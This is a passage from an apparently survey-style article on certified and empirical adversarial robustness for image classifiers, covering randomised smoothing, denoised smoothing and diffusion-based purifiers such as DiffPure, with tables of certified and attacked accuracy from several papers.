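Every accuracy figure so far depends on the attack used to measure it, and many defences that looked strong failed against a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by giving each image a radius within which no attack can change the label. Researchers have used it with denoisers trained on pixels and with denoisers trained on the classifier's output, so the two can be compared without relying on any particular attack.

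### How a certificate works

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. It then classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Smoothing*, give the radius that Cohen and colleagues had proved a year earlier:

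R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph "cat" and the other 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change with an L2 length below 0.64 can make "dog" the majority label. With a 99% to 1% vote, R would be 1.16.

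The guarantee holds because a small shift in the image shifts all of its noisy copies equally. The old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the vote can change only a little. Each class's Φ⁻¹ value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, so the gap between two classes changes by at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R, which is the margin condition m/L with the gap as m and 2/σ as L. For an ordinary deep network L is unknown and possibly huge, but with smoothing the choice of σ sets it in advance.

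The true p_A is unknown, so researchers estimate a lower bound from a large sample, usually with 99.9% confidence. At that confidence, R is at most about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, even if they all get the same label. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the copies harder to classify. Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that get the right label with a certified radius of at least r.

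### Training the denoiser on pixels or on the classifier's output

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of the classifier, a method now called denoised smoothing. The certificate covers the denoiser and classifier as one system, and it stays valid even if the denoiser is poor. A poor denoiser only lowers p_A, the share of purified copies that the classifier gets right.

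They kept the classifier fixed and trained denoisers in three ways. The first minimised the squared pixel error between the purified copy and the clean image. The second minimised a "stability" loss, which needs no true labels and is low when the classifier gives the purified copy the label it gave the clean image. The third fine-tuned a pixel-trained denoiser on the stability loss.

On CIFAR-10, the stability loss alone gave the best certificates. On ImageNet, fine-tuning a pixel-trained denoiser on the stability loss beat pixel training alone, but training with only the stability loss would have taken too much computation to test. The stability-trained denoisers left visible artefacts in the images but still gave better certificates, much as Liao and colleagues' logit-trained purifier had restored labels while adding pixel noise. The pixel loss did better in at least one case. *Improved,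 Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021), which tested both kinds of denoiser with a different type of noise, also describes stability training as the best-performing method.

Salman and colleagues plotted the results for each loss as curves and tabulated only the best certified accuracies, which they obtained with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the second row, the denoiser's designer could query the classifier but not compute its gradients, and so trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers.

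| System | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 7% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Denoiser, query access only | 45% | 20% | 13% | 31% | 12% |
| Denoiser, full access | 56% | 41% | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 59% | 45% | 21% | 52% | 39% |

Pixel training does not use the classifier, so it was also possible with query access only. If the second row gives the best result across all losses, a pixel-trained denoiser reached at most 20% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, about half the best result with full access. On ImageNet, full access added only two points at the same radius. The last row also shows that these denoisers were far from making noisy ImageNet photographs recognisable.

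### A diffusion model trained without the classifier

Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, achieved much higher certified accuracy without a training loss computed from the classifier's output. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths and is normally used to generate images. It trains on the squared error in its noise estimate, a pixel-level loss. The researchers used both the diffusion model and the classifier as downloaded.

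The only adjustment is to the scale of the image. A diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α plus noise of standard deviation √(1 − α), where α falls as the noise gets stronger. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose the noise level at which

σ² = (1 − α)/α

and multiplied the noisy copy by √α. They then ran the diffusion model once and classified its estimate of the clean image.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 33% for Salman and colleagues' denoiser, and 54.3% at radius 1.0, compared with 14%. But they had also replaced the ResNet-50 with BEiT-large, a far stronger classifier with 305 million parameters, so these figures do not separate the denoiser's effect from the classifier's.

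On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues tested a Wide-ResNet trained only on that dataset and a vision transformer (ViT) that had first been trained on a much larger set of photographs. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, later ran the same method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the architecture that Salman and colleagues had used.

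| Denoiser | Classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom, best with full access | ResNet-110 | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion, pixel loss | ResNet-110 | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion, pixel loss | Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion, pixel loss | ViT | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |

With the same classifier architecture, the diffusion model was only three to five points better than the older denoiser. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 500 images, so part of that gap could be due to chance. Replacing ResNet-110 with the ViT added about 18 points at radius 0.5. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore appears only with a better classifier. None of these comparisons paired the older denoiser with the ViT, so it is unclear how much that denoiser would have helped a strong classifier.

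The table shows that a pixel-trained denoiser can match one trained on the classifier's output. Something other than pixel training evidently held back the earlier pixel-trained denoisers, at least in part. The table does not show that pixel losses are better than output losses, because the diffusion model also differs from the older denoisers in size and training.

The range of noise used in training explains some of the difference. Salman and colleagues had trained a separate denoiser for each σ. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured the ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images purified at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that strength, 68.1% with one trained on three strengths, and 72.3% with one trained on the usual full range. All of these models had the same pixel-level objective, so the 12-point gap came from the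 training noise alone.

### Why random noise is easier on a pixel loss

In 2017, a pixel-trained U-Net removed more than half of the pixel error but still left nearly every label wrong. Pixel training did much better here because the denoisers had a different task. Salman and colleagues stress that their denoisers are meant to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender adds, not adversarial noise.

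On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of about 28, while the certified radii are mostly below 1. The attacker can choose the worst change within the radius but not the noise, which is far larger and differs in every copy of the image. After denoising, the remaining error comes mostly from the denoiser's imperfect estimate of this random noise, and classifiers tolerate random errors far better than what is left of an attack.

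Good certificates for a pixel-trained denoiser are therefore poor evidence that it would restore an attacked image's label without the added noise and the majority vote. Unlike Gaussian noise, the perturbations that the purifiers in the earlier sections faced were optimised.

The certified radii are also small compared with the attacks in those sections. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, an L2 distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all pixel values changes each value by about a third of an 8-bit step. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12, well beyond any radius in these papers.

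### Blur and invented content

When noise has destroyed part of an image, many originals are possible, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average. An average of several sharp pictures is usually blurred. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, illustrate this with a world that contains only two "images", the numbers +1 and −1. Given a noisy value y, the best estimate by squared error is

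x̂ = tanh(y/σ²)

With σ = 1 and y = 0.2, this is about 0.2, which is neither of the two possible images. Its expected squared error is 0.96. Guessing +1, the more likely original, has an expected squared error of 1.6, because the guess is wrong 40% of the time. The expected pixel loss is therefore lower for an output that could never have been the original.

Whether this matters depends on the classifier. One that separates the two images at zero gives 0.2 and +1 the same label, but a classifier trained only on sharp photographs may perform poorly on a blurred one.

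A diffusion model can produce sharper images by removing the noise in many small steps and adding a little fresh noise after each one. Carlini and colleagues found that this made the classifier less accurate than removing the noise in a single pass. The single pass gave blurred but mostly faithful images, while the many-step process filled in realistic details that were not in the original and sometimes changed what the image showed. Each addition of noise also destroys some of the remaining information about the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise attributes some of the weakness of multi-step methods to the variance that extra steps introduce.

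The fresh noise seems to do more harm than the sharpening. When Carlini and colleagues used a multi-step method that adds no noise along the way, the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on images purified at σ = 1.0 rose from 35.8% to 53.8%. The ViT gained only about three points, from 50.8% to 54.0%, probably because it was already more accurate on blurred images.

Denoisers can also change an image's content in the same way every time. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, describe diffusion models that are "over-confident", for example because they associate certain backgrounds with a particular class. Such a denoiser may turn nearly all the noisy copies of an image into pictures of the same wrong class. The smoothed classifier would then give the wrong label with a large certified radius, because the certificate guarantees only that the label is stable.

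Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the diffusion model through the classifier's output to reduce this effect. The new objective rewards consistent results when the original is recoverable and varied results when it is not, so that a split vote indicates uncertainty. They combined this with a cascade that starts with the strongest noise and moves to weaker noise whenever the vote is too close. In one experiment, the whole system raised accuracy on clean images from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. The cascade probably accounts for much of the gain on clean images, since weaker noise leaves more of the image intact.

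### Fine-tuning on perceptual similarity

Li and colleagues wanted to produce sharp images that kept their original content in a single pass. They used a consistency model, a network that learns from a diffusion model to turn a noisy image into a realistic one in one step. Because a realistic image can still show the wrong thing, they fine-tuned the model to bring each purified image closer to its original by LPIPS, which compares the features that a separate pretrained network extracts from the two images.

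They also fine-tuned the same model on L1 and L2 pixel distance, so this is one of the better-controlled comparisons of losses. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ViT classifier, followed by the FID at σ = 0.5. FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean the purified images as a group look more like the clean ones.

| Fine-tuning loss | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | FID |
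|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 77.2% | 59.8% | 33.2% | 155.3 |
| L1 pixel distance | 89.4% | 76.4% | 59.6% | 31.4% | 205.7 |
| L2 pixel distance | 90.0% | 77.0% | 59.8% | 33.4% | 214.8 |
| LPIPS | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 35.4% | 100.9 |

Fine-tuning on pixel distance (L2) brought no clear gain in certified accuracy at any radius, while fine-tuning on LPIPS added about two percentage points at every radius above zero in the table. The earlier results for feature-level losses showed a much larger effect in the same direction. Li and colleagues tested 500 images, so the gain at radius 0.5 is 13 images. FID does not reliably indicate the size of the effect, since L2 fine-tuning made FID much worse but left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

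LPIPS fine-tuning also reduced the average distance between purified and original images, so pixel similarity and certified accuracy improved together. Li and colleagues argue that a lower average distance should help. If the average is T, then the share of purified images further than r from their originals is at most T/r. Setting r to a safe distance, such as m/L, limits how many labels can change. But the bound is uninformative when T is larger than the safe distance, which is very likely for ordinary classifiers. The ResNet-56 in Brau and colleagues' example changed its label at a distance of only 0.07.

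Even before fine-tuning, the consistency model's outputs were closer to the originals than the one-pass diffusion model's, although the one-pass model is trained on squared error. The consistency model comes from a newer diffusion model, which may be a better denoiser.

Li and colleagues also compared their purifier with a diffusion model that Jeong and Shin fine-tuned through the output of a Wide-ResNet. With that Wide-ResNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was nearly the same, at 59.8% for the LPIPS version and 59.2% for the output-trained one. With a ViT the figures were 62.4% and 57.2%, and with a ResNet-56 they were 57.6% and 52.6%. Training on general-purpose features may therefore transfer to new classifiers better than training on one classifier's output. However, the two purifiers started from different models, and with the ViT the consistency model was already ahead without fine-tuning.

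### Adapting the classifier to the purified images

Another option is to keep the denoiser fixed and train the classifier on its outputs. Carlini and colleagues did this with the Wide-ResNet and raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% without changing the denoiser's pixel error. This was slightly higher than the ViT's certified accuracy without fine-tuning.

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with training a classifier on every purified image. If the denoiser has turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, training the classifier to label it a dog teaches it something false. The paper shows ImageNet photographs purified at σ = 1.0 that look plausible but have lost the features of their original class.

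Their method keeps only the purified images that the classifier still assigns to the original class. If every purified copy of a photograph passes this test, the method also searches near each residual x̂ − x for the one that most disturbs the classifier, and trains on that too. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues' system, even though the classifier was less than a third of the size. At radius 0.5 the gain was less than one percentage point. A larger gain would be expected at the larger radius, because stronger noise leaves a denoiser more room to change the content.

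The selection rule does not distinguish changed content from classifier error. Jang and colleagues call any purified image "hallucinated" if the classifier gives it a different label, so a faithful but blurred image of a dog may fail. They partly account for this by repeating the selection as the classifier improves. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, excluding the failed images from the ordinary classification loss raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 only from 31.2% to 32.5% and lowered accuracy at radius zero from 52.4% to 48.1%. But selection was essential in the search for harmful residuals, where accuracy at radius zero fell to 11.2% without it, close to random guessing among ten classes.

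Hedayatnia and colleagues started from the pixel residual itself. If ε is the noise added to an image, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the residual is

x̂ − x = σ · (ε − ε̂)

The same error in the estimate therefore produces a larger pixel distance when the noise is stronger. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the L2 and LPIPS distances to the originals both rose steadily with σ, so for random noise the pixel and feature-based measures showed the same decline in purification quality.

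They trained the classifier to withstand the residual instead of reducing it. Starting from random noise, they adjusted ε, usually in a single gradient step, to make the purified image as hard to classify as possible, then trained on the result. The table shows certified accuracy for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. All three rows use the same diffusion model, so the average pixel distance to the originals is also the same for a given σ.

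| Classifier training | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Images purified from random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Images purified from chosen noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

At radius 1.0, certified accuracy doubled, although the purified images did not improve. Most of the gain came from training on ordinary denoising errors, and the search for harmful noise added four points. In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy at that radius rose in the same order, from 54% to 59% to 64%.

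A certified classifier can also work without a purified image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes a model that learns to map noisy images directly to labels. Fine-tuning also trains it to give two noisy copies of the same image the same prediction. A certificate requires only that the right label win the vote across noisy copies by a large enough margin, so the system doesn't have to produce an image that looks like the original.

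## 2022–2026: diffusion purifiers that move images away from the originals

Randomised smoothing gives no guarantee for attacks of the usual size, such as 8/255 per pixel value. From 2022, diffusion models became the most widely used purifiers against those attacks. They have no certificate, so their measured robustness again depends on the strength of the test attack. In later measurements, the outputs of the best-known diffusion purifier were further from the originals than the attacked images were, although its designers had described it as recovering clean images.

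### Adding noise and removing it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise to the attacked image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The model removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise after each one, whereas the certified methods mostly used a single pass. It was trained only on ordinary images, with a pixel-level loss and without the classifier.

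On CIFAR-10, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about five times the 0.031 by which the attack may change each value, so the noise should drown out the attack but preserve the broad content of the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images. But too much noise also destroys the content. As they added more noise, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell.

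They describe the second step as recovering the clean image, and write of some purified faces that they "match the clean images". Their own theory does not show this. With high probability, they prove,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x* − x‖ + A + B

where A and B are zero without added noise and grow with it. The right-hand side is never smaller than the attack itself, so the theorem allows purification to move every image further from its original. With the CIFAR-10 settings, A alone is more than 13, while an attack of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74.

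### From 70.64% to about 46%

DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 that used no extra training data reached 65.24%.

The result depended on a gradient that is hard to compute. An attacker has to trace each pixel's effect through about a hundred denoising steps, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the path by solving a second equation. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness as the reasons existing attacks did badly against diffusion purifiers.

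Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that the adjoint method is only as accurate as its numerical solver. They ran the denoising in fewer, larger steps during the attack so that the gradient fitted in memory. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with theirs. In a separate re-evaluation, it was 45.83%.

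Measured accuracy also depends on how much computation the attack uses. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured 55.96% accuracy with DiffPure against an attack with 20 steps and ten random runs per step, but 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 runs per step. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built the patch-masking purifier.) Without a purifier, their classifier got every image wrong under the weaker attack, so DiffPure does protect the classifier, though much less than first reported.

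### Further from the original than before

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested whether this protection comes from moving images back towards their originals. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255, purified them with a DiffPure-style system, and compared the purified images with the clean ones.

Purification increased the average L2 distance to the clean image from 1.077 to 3.641, equivalent to a drop in PSNR from about 34 dB to about 24 dB. The largest change to any pixel value rose from 0.031 to 0.316, and SSIM fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The classifier still labelled 71.9% of the purified images correctly.

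The attack had almost no effect on the final distance. Purified images were 3.695 from their originals after a stronger attack with EOT, and 3.598 after random noise within the same pixel limit. On ImageNet, with a BPDA attack at 4/255, purification increased the distance from 3.5 to 17.7. Most of the distance must therefore come from the purifier's own changes to the image. The 2017 autoencoder similarly left the same pixel error whether or not an image had been attacked.

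Purification did bring images closer to their originals when they started far enough away. It reduced random noise with a length of 16.1 to 9.3, and noise with a length of 4.0 to 3.8. The purifier's own error is about 3.6, so it cannot bring an image closer when that image is only 1 away from its original.

The classifier tolerates a residual of 3.6 even though an attack of length 1 defeats it, and a rough calculation with figures from the first section suggests why. Brau and colleagues' ResNet-56 changed its label at a distance of 0.07 in the worst direction. By Fawzi and colleagues' √d rule, such a network should withstand random noise of length 0.07 × √3,072, or about 3.9. The close agreement with 3.6 is partly luck, since the purifier's error is not purely random noise and the 0.07 comes from one image, but the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

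### How randomness hides the attack

DiffPure draws new random noise each time it runs, so the same image gives different outputs. Liu and Wei compared the effect of this noise with the effect of small changes to the input. When they purified one clean image repeatedly with fresh noise, the outputs lay on average 3.28 from their common centre. When they kept the noise fixed and varied the input by random perturbations of length 1.0, the average distance was 0.24. The purifier's noise produced about 170 times as much variance as the perturbations.

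This makes attacks difficult because the most damaging perturbation depends on the noise, and the attacker optimises it for one set of random draws while the defender uses another. Liu and Wei computed attacks for two different sets and found that their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. An attack made for one set and tested on another left accuracy at 77.4%.

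EOT is meant to deal with this, but it raised the similarity to the most effective direction to only 0.17. Liu and Wei argue that EOT should be seen as a kind of transfer attack, because it optimizes a perturbation to work on average across many runs, while the test uses a single run.

They then removed the mismatch by using the same random draws in the attack and in the test. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, where they could afford only BPDA, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They divide a purifier's measured accuracy accordingly:

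accuracy = accuracy with fixed randomness + gain from randomness

On CIFAR-10, attacks that pointed in the wrong direction accounted for about 48 points of the apparent robustness, leaving 23.7%.

Liu and Wei explain the size of that gain with a simple geometric model. Around a clean image there is an effective direction, and a perturbation η changes the label only if it goes far enough that way:

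ρ · ‖η‖ > γ

Here ρ is the cosine similarity between η and the effective direction, and γ is the distance to the boundary. Permitted perturbations of a given length that meet this condition form a cap on a sphere. If the model is right, accuracy should drop suddenly as a perturbation turns from a random direction towards the effective one. Liu and Wei tested this on 1,000 images with the classifier alone, using 100 random directions for each image. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the turn.

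The model is only approximate. Real attacks did more damage than random perturbations adjusted to have the same similarity, so they also exploit curves in the boundary.

### Is fixed randomness a fair test?

Liu and colleagues independently proposed the same test and used it to question the usual explanation of DiffPure, that the initial noise removes the attack. They compared a purifier that adds fresh noise during denoising with one that denoises deterministically. When the attacker knew only the initial noise, the first purifier kept much of its robustness and the deterministic one lost nearly all of it. The protection therefore came from noise the attacker could not predict, since both purifiers should have stayed about equally robust if the initial noise had removed the attack.

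Nie and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2022. When they made DiffPure's denoising deterministic instead of random, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although its accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

Liu and colleagues consider the test realistic if the attacker knows the seed or starting state of the random number generator, but a defender can draw fresh, secret noise for every image. An attacker who doesn't know the seed or state will not get accuracy down to 23.7% by this route. Liu and colleagues treat this unpredictability as a real form of protection and suggest making the gradients more variable to strengthen it. Unpredictability also increases the computation an attack needs. Their strongest test, on 1,024 ImageNet photographs, took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

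However, this protection weakens when attackers use more computation, as the fall from 55.96% to 48.93% shows. Liu and Wei's model predicts further losses for any attack that gets closer to the effective direction. When the attacker didn't know the purifier's randomness, none of their attacks had a similarity to that direction much above 0.2, so it is unclear how close a better attack could get. Robust accuracy also usually counts only one run per image, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets new noise each time and may need only one success.

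Both figures are therefore valid. Accuracy with fresh noise estimates how well a system would withstand a particular attacker. Accuracy with fixed noise is better for judging what purification restores, since it excludes attacks that failed only because the noise changed.

### Compression around the purified clean image

The remaining 23.7% still needs an explanation, since it cannot come from a smaller pixel distance to the original. Liu and Wei look instead at the distance to the *purified* clean image. Write f for the purifier with its random draws fixed. The residual then splits into two parts:

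x̂ − x = [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − x]

The first bracket is what is left of the attack. The second is what the purifier does to the clean image anyway. Liu and Wei define the compression rate of a perturbation η as

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

and average it over random perturbations within the attack's pixel limit. A rate of 1 means that the purifier leaves the length of a perturbation unchanged, and 0 means that it removes the perturbation completely.

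For the standard purifier the rate was 0.231, so a perturbation of length 1.08 would shrink to about 0.25. The purifier's own change to the image has a length of about 3.6, so pixel distance to the original measures almost entirely that change. The classifier mostly tolerates it, still labeling 85.8% of purified clean images correctly. Whether the label survives the attack depends mainly on the much smaller perturbation that remains.

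Liu and Wei used the compression rate to predict accuracy without attacking the purifier. They searched for the smallest attack that fooled the classifier on each purified clean image, then counted the images for which that attack was larger than 8/255 multiplied by the compression rate. For a rate of 0.231, this threshold is about 1.8/255.

They did this for three ways of running the diffusion model. DDPM adds noise at the start and during denoising. The reverse-only version skips the noise at the start. DDIM adds noise at the start and then denoises deterministically. The accuracies in the table were measured with the randomness fixed.

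| Sampler | L2 distance to clean image, before and after | SSIM after | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 → 3.641 | 0.796 | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 0.837 | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 1.080 → 2.810 | 0.869 | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

DDIM's outputs were the closest to the originals by both pixel distance and SSIM, but it was the least robust of the three. Predictions from the compression rate ranked the three correctly and came within six points of the measured accuracy. Two of the predictions were too high, which is not surprising because the rate is an average over random perturbations, while an attacker can search for those that the purifier compresses least.

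Compression helps only when it is strong. With only ten denoising steps, the reverse-only version had a rate of 0.461, so it removed more than half of a typical perturbation, but accuracy was still 0.6%. The linear classifier in the first section behaved the same way.

### Similar distributions and similar meaning

A purifier might also help by making attacked images look like clean images in general, without matching their own originals. Liu and Wei tested this with FID, and purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean images. In an appendix, they measured each image's distance from its original in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Distances in that space should reflect what a picture shows more than its exact pixels.

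The table gives their results for the reverse-only version with different numbers of denoising steps. A negative change in CLIP distance means purification brought the images closer to their originals.

| Denoising steps | FID after purification | Change in CLIP distance | Compression rate | Accuracy, fixed randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.192 | −0.046 | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.150 | −0.036 | 0.355 | 3.5% |
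| 50 | 0.161 | −0.010 | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.184 | +0.014 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | +0.027 | 0.177 | 43.0% |

FID was lowest at 20 steps, where accuracy was only 3.5%, and highest at 150 steps, where accuracy was best. CLIP distance rose as the system became more robust, meaning its outputs resembled the originals less. Of the three measures, only the compression rate improved every time accuracy did.

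Feature distance may still matter. CLIP and the network behind FID are not the classifier under attack, and an attack designed for a WideResNet may shift their features much less than the WideResNet's. A layer-by-layer comparison inside the WideResNet, like the one Liao and colleagues made for their denoisers, would show whether the purifier restores the features that determine the prediction.

### Why diffusion models compress, and how far the account reaches

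At each denoising step, a diffusion model moves the image towards regions where images are more probable. Liu and Wei illustrate the effect with data that follow a bell curve in every direction. One step of size h multiplies the difference between two nearby images by

1 − h/σ²

in a direction where the data have variance σ². Suppose h is 0.001. In a direction where images vary a lot, with σ² = 1, 20 steps leave 98% of the difference. In a direction where they vary little, with σ² = 0.01, 20 steps leave only 12%.

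Natural images seem to vary a lot in relatively few directions and very little in most others. Denoising removes most of a random-looking pattern, which lies mostly in the directions with little variation, but largely keeps a change that turns one plausible picture into another. The initial noise contributes little to this effect, since on its own it shrinks differences only to about 90% of their original size.

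The evidence for the account comes from one classifier on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Liu and Wei predict accuracy under attack of 42.2% for DDPM and 38.0% and 0.5% for two other samplers, and they leave these predictions for others to test. The prediction for DDPM looks too high. In the closest measurement in their paper, the BPDA attack with fixed randomness left 29.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and an attack with full gradients would probably leave less. However, accuracy on clean images differs between the two experiments, so they may not use quite the same system.

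If compression protects the label, training should be able to improve that compression. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on images with added perturbations, adjusted to look like Gaussian noise. The loss was still the squared pixel distance to the clean image. When they chose perturbations to maximize the pixel error, accuracy under PGD with EOT was 46.97%, compared with 47.27% before fine-tuning. When they chose perturbations to make a classifier fail, accuracy rose to 51.46%. For a deterministic sampler, the corresponding figures were 40.92%, 43.16% and 47.85%. A pixel-level loss can therefore improve a diffusion purifier, provided that the training perturbations are chosen to make a classifier fail.

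### Purifiers that stay close to the attacked image

Some designers have tried to limit how much a diffusion purifier changes the image. They cannot use the clean original, so they keep the output close to the attacked image. GDMP, whose accuracy fell to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's tests, pulls each denoising step towards the attacked image. This pull made little difference in Liu and colleagues' tests. Accuracy was 40.82% without it, 40.97% with a pull based on squared pixel error and 38.18% with one based on SSIM.

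FreqPure, the method of *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), is more selective about which parts of the attacked image it keeps. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, or position. The low-frequency waves carry broad shapes, and the high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Attacks damage amplitude and phase more at higher frequencies. At every denoising step, FreqPure therefore copies the low-frequency amplitudes from the attacked image and keeps the low-frequency phases within a set distance of those of the attacked image.

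*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds more noise to the frequency bands where the image has low amplitude, which tend to be the high-frequency bands where attacks concentrate. It measures the average amplitude M in each band and weights the noise by roughly 1/M^γ, where γ controls how strongly the weights differ. FreqPure then guides the denoising.

Huang and colleagues report that purification moves attacked images closer to the clean originals, the opposite of what Liu and Wei found. Both groups used CIFAR-10, so the original images were the same size. The table compares the two groups' scores; those from Huang and colleagues are for a CLIP classifier with a ResNet-50 architecture.

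| Image compared with the clean original | SSIM, Liu and Wei | SSIM, Huang and colleagues | LPIPS, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.391 |
| After DiffPure | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.211 |
| After FreqPure | – | 0.918 | 0.122 |
| After MANI-Pure | – | 0.927 | 0.114 |

The two papers report roughly the same score for DiffPure's outputs but different scores for the attacked images, 0.965 in one and 0.818 in the other. If the attacked images score 0.818, even DiffPure seems to bring them slightly closer to the originals, but if they score 0.965, even MANI-Pure would move them further away.

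Differences between the attacks probably explain part of this gap. Huang and colleagues' attacks move each pixel value by 0.007 per step for ten steps, enough to push most values to the maximum change of 0.031. The perturbation's L2 length would then be close to its maximum of 1.74. Liu and Wei used steps of about 0.001, and their perturbations averaged 1.08 in length. If the loss in SSIM is proportional to the squared error, the longer perturbation would lower the score from 0.965 to about 0.91, which still leaves a large gap. SSIM also depends on its window size and on whether the images are enlarged first, as CLIP requires, and either could account for the rest.

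DiffPure roughly halves an attacked image's distance to the original when measured by LPIPS, but hardly changes it when measured by SSIM. This may be because an attack's fine pattern disturbs the network features that LPIPS compares more than the local structure that SSIM compares.

Huang and colleagues scored MANI-Pure and DiffPure in the same way, and by that measure MANI-Pure's outputs seem to resemble the originals more. MANI-Pure was also more accurate with a larger CLIP classifier, reaching 91.02% under PGD with EOT, compared with 85.55% for DiffPure. On clean images the two reached 94.14% and 86.52%, so most of the advantage existed before any attack. Preserving more of the picture evidently helps the classifier.

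The high accuracies under attack are less convincing. With CLIP, the attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only about one point. With a WideResNet-28-10, in the same paper, DiffPure had 56.84% accuracy under PGD and MANI-Pure had 61.32%. CLIP is not robust, since its accuracy under attack was 2.15% without a purifier. More likely, the drop was small because the attack took only ten steps and failed to find a change to the image that works against the purifier and CLIP together. Huang and colleagues found that more steps made little difference, but extra steps do not help much if the gradient is misleading.

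Another drawback is that copying anything from the attacked image preserves the attacker's changes to whatever is copied. In Liu and Wei's terms, the copied amplitudes have a compression rate of 1. This is harmless as long as attacks concentrate on high frequencies, but an attacker who knows about the copying has a reason to use low frequencies instead.

### More noise, with a limit on how close the output may come

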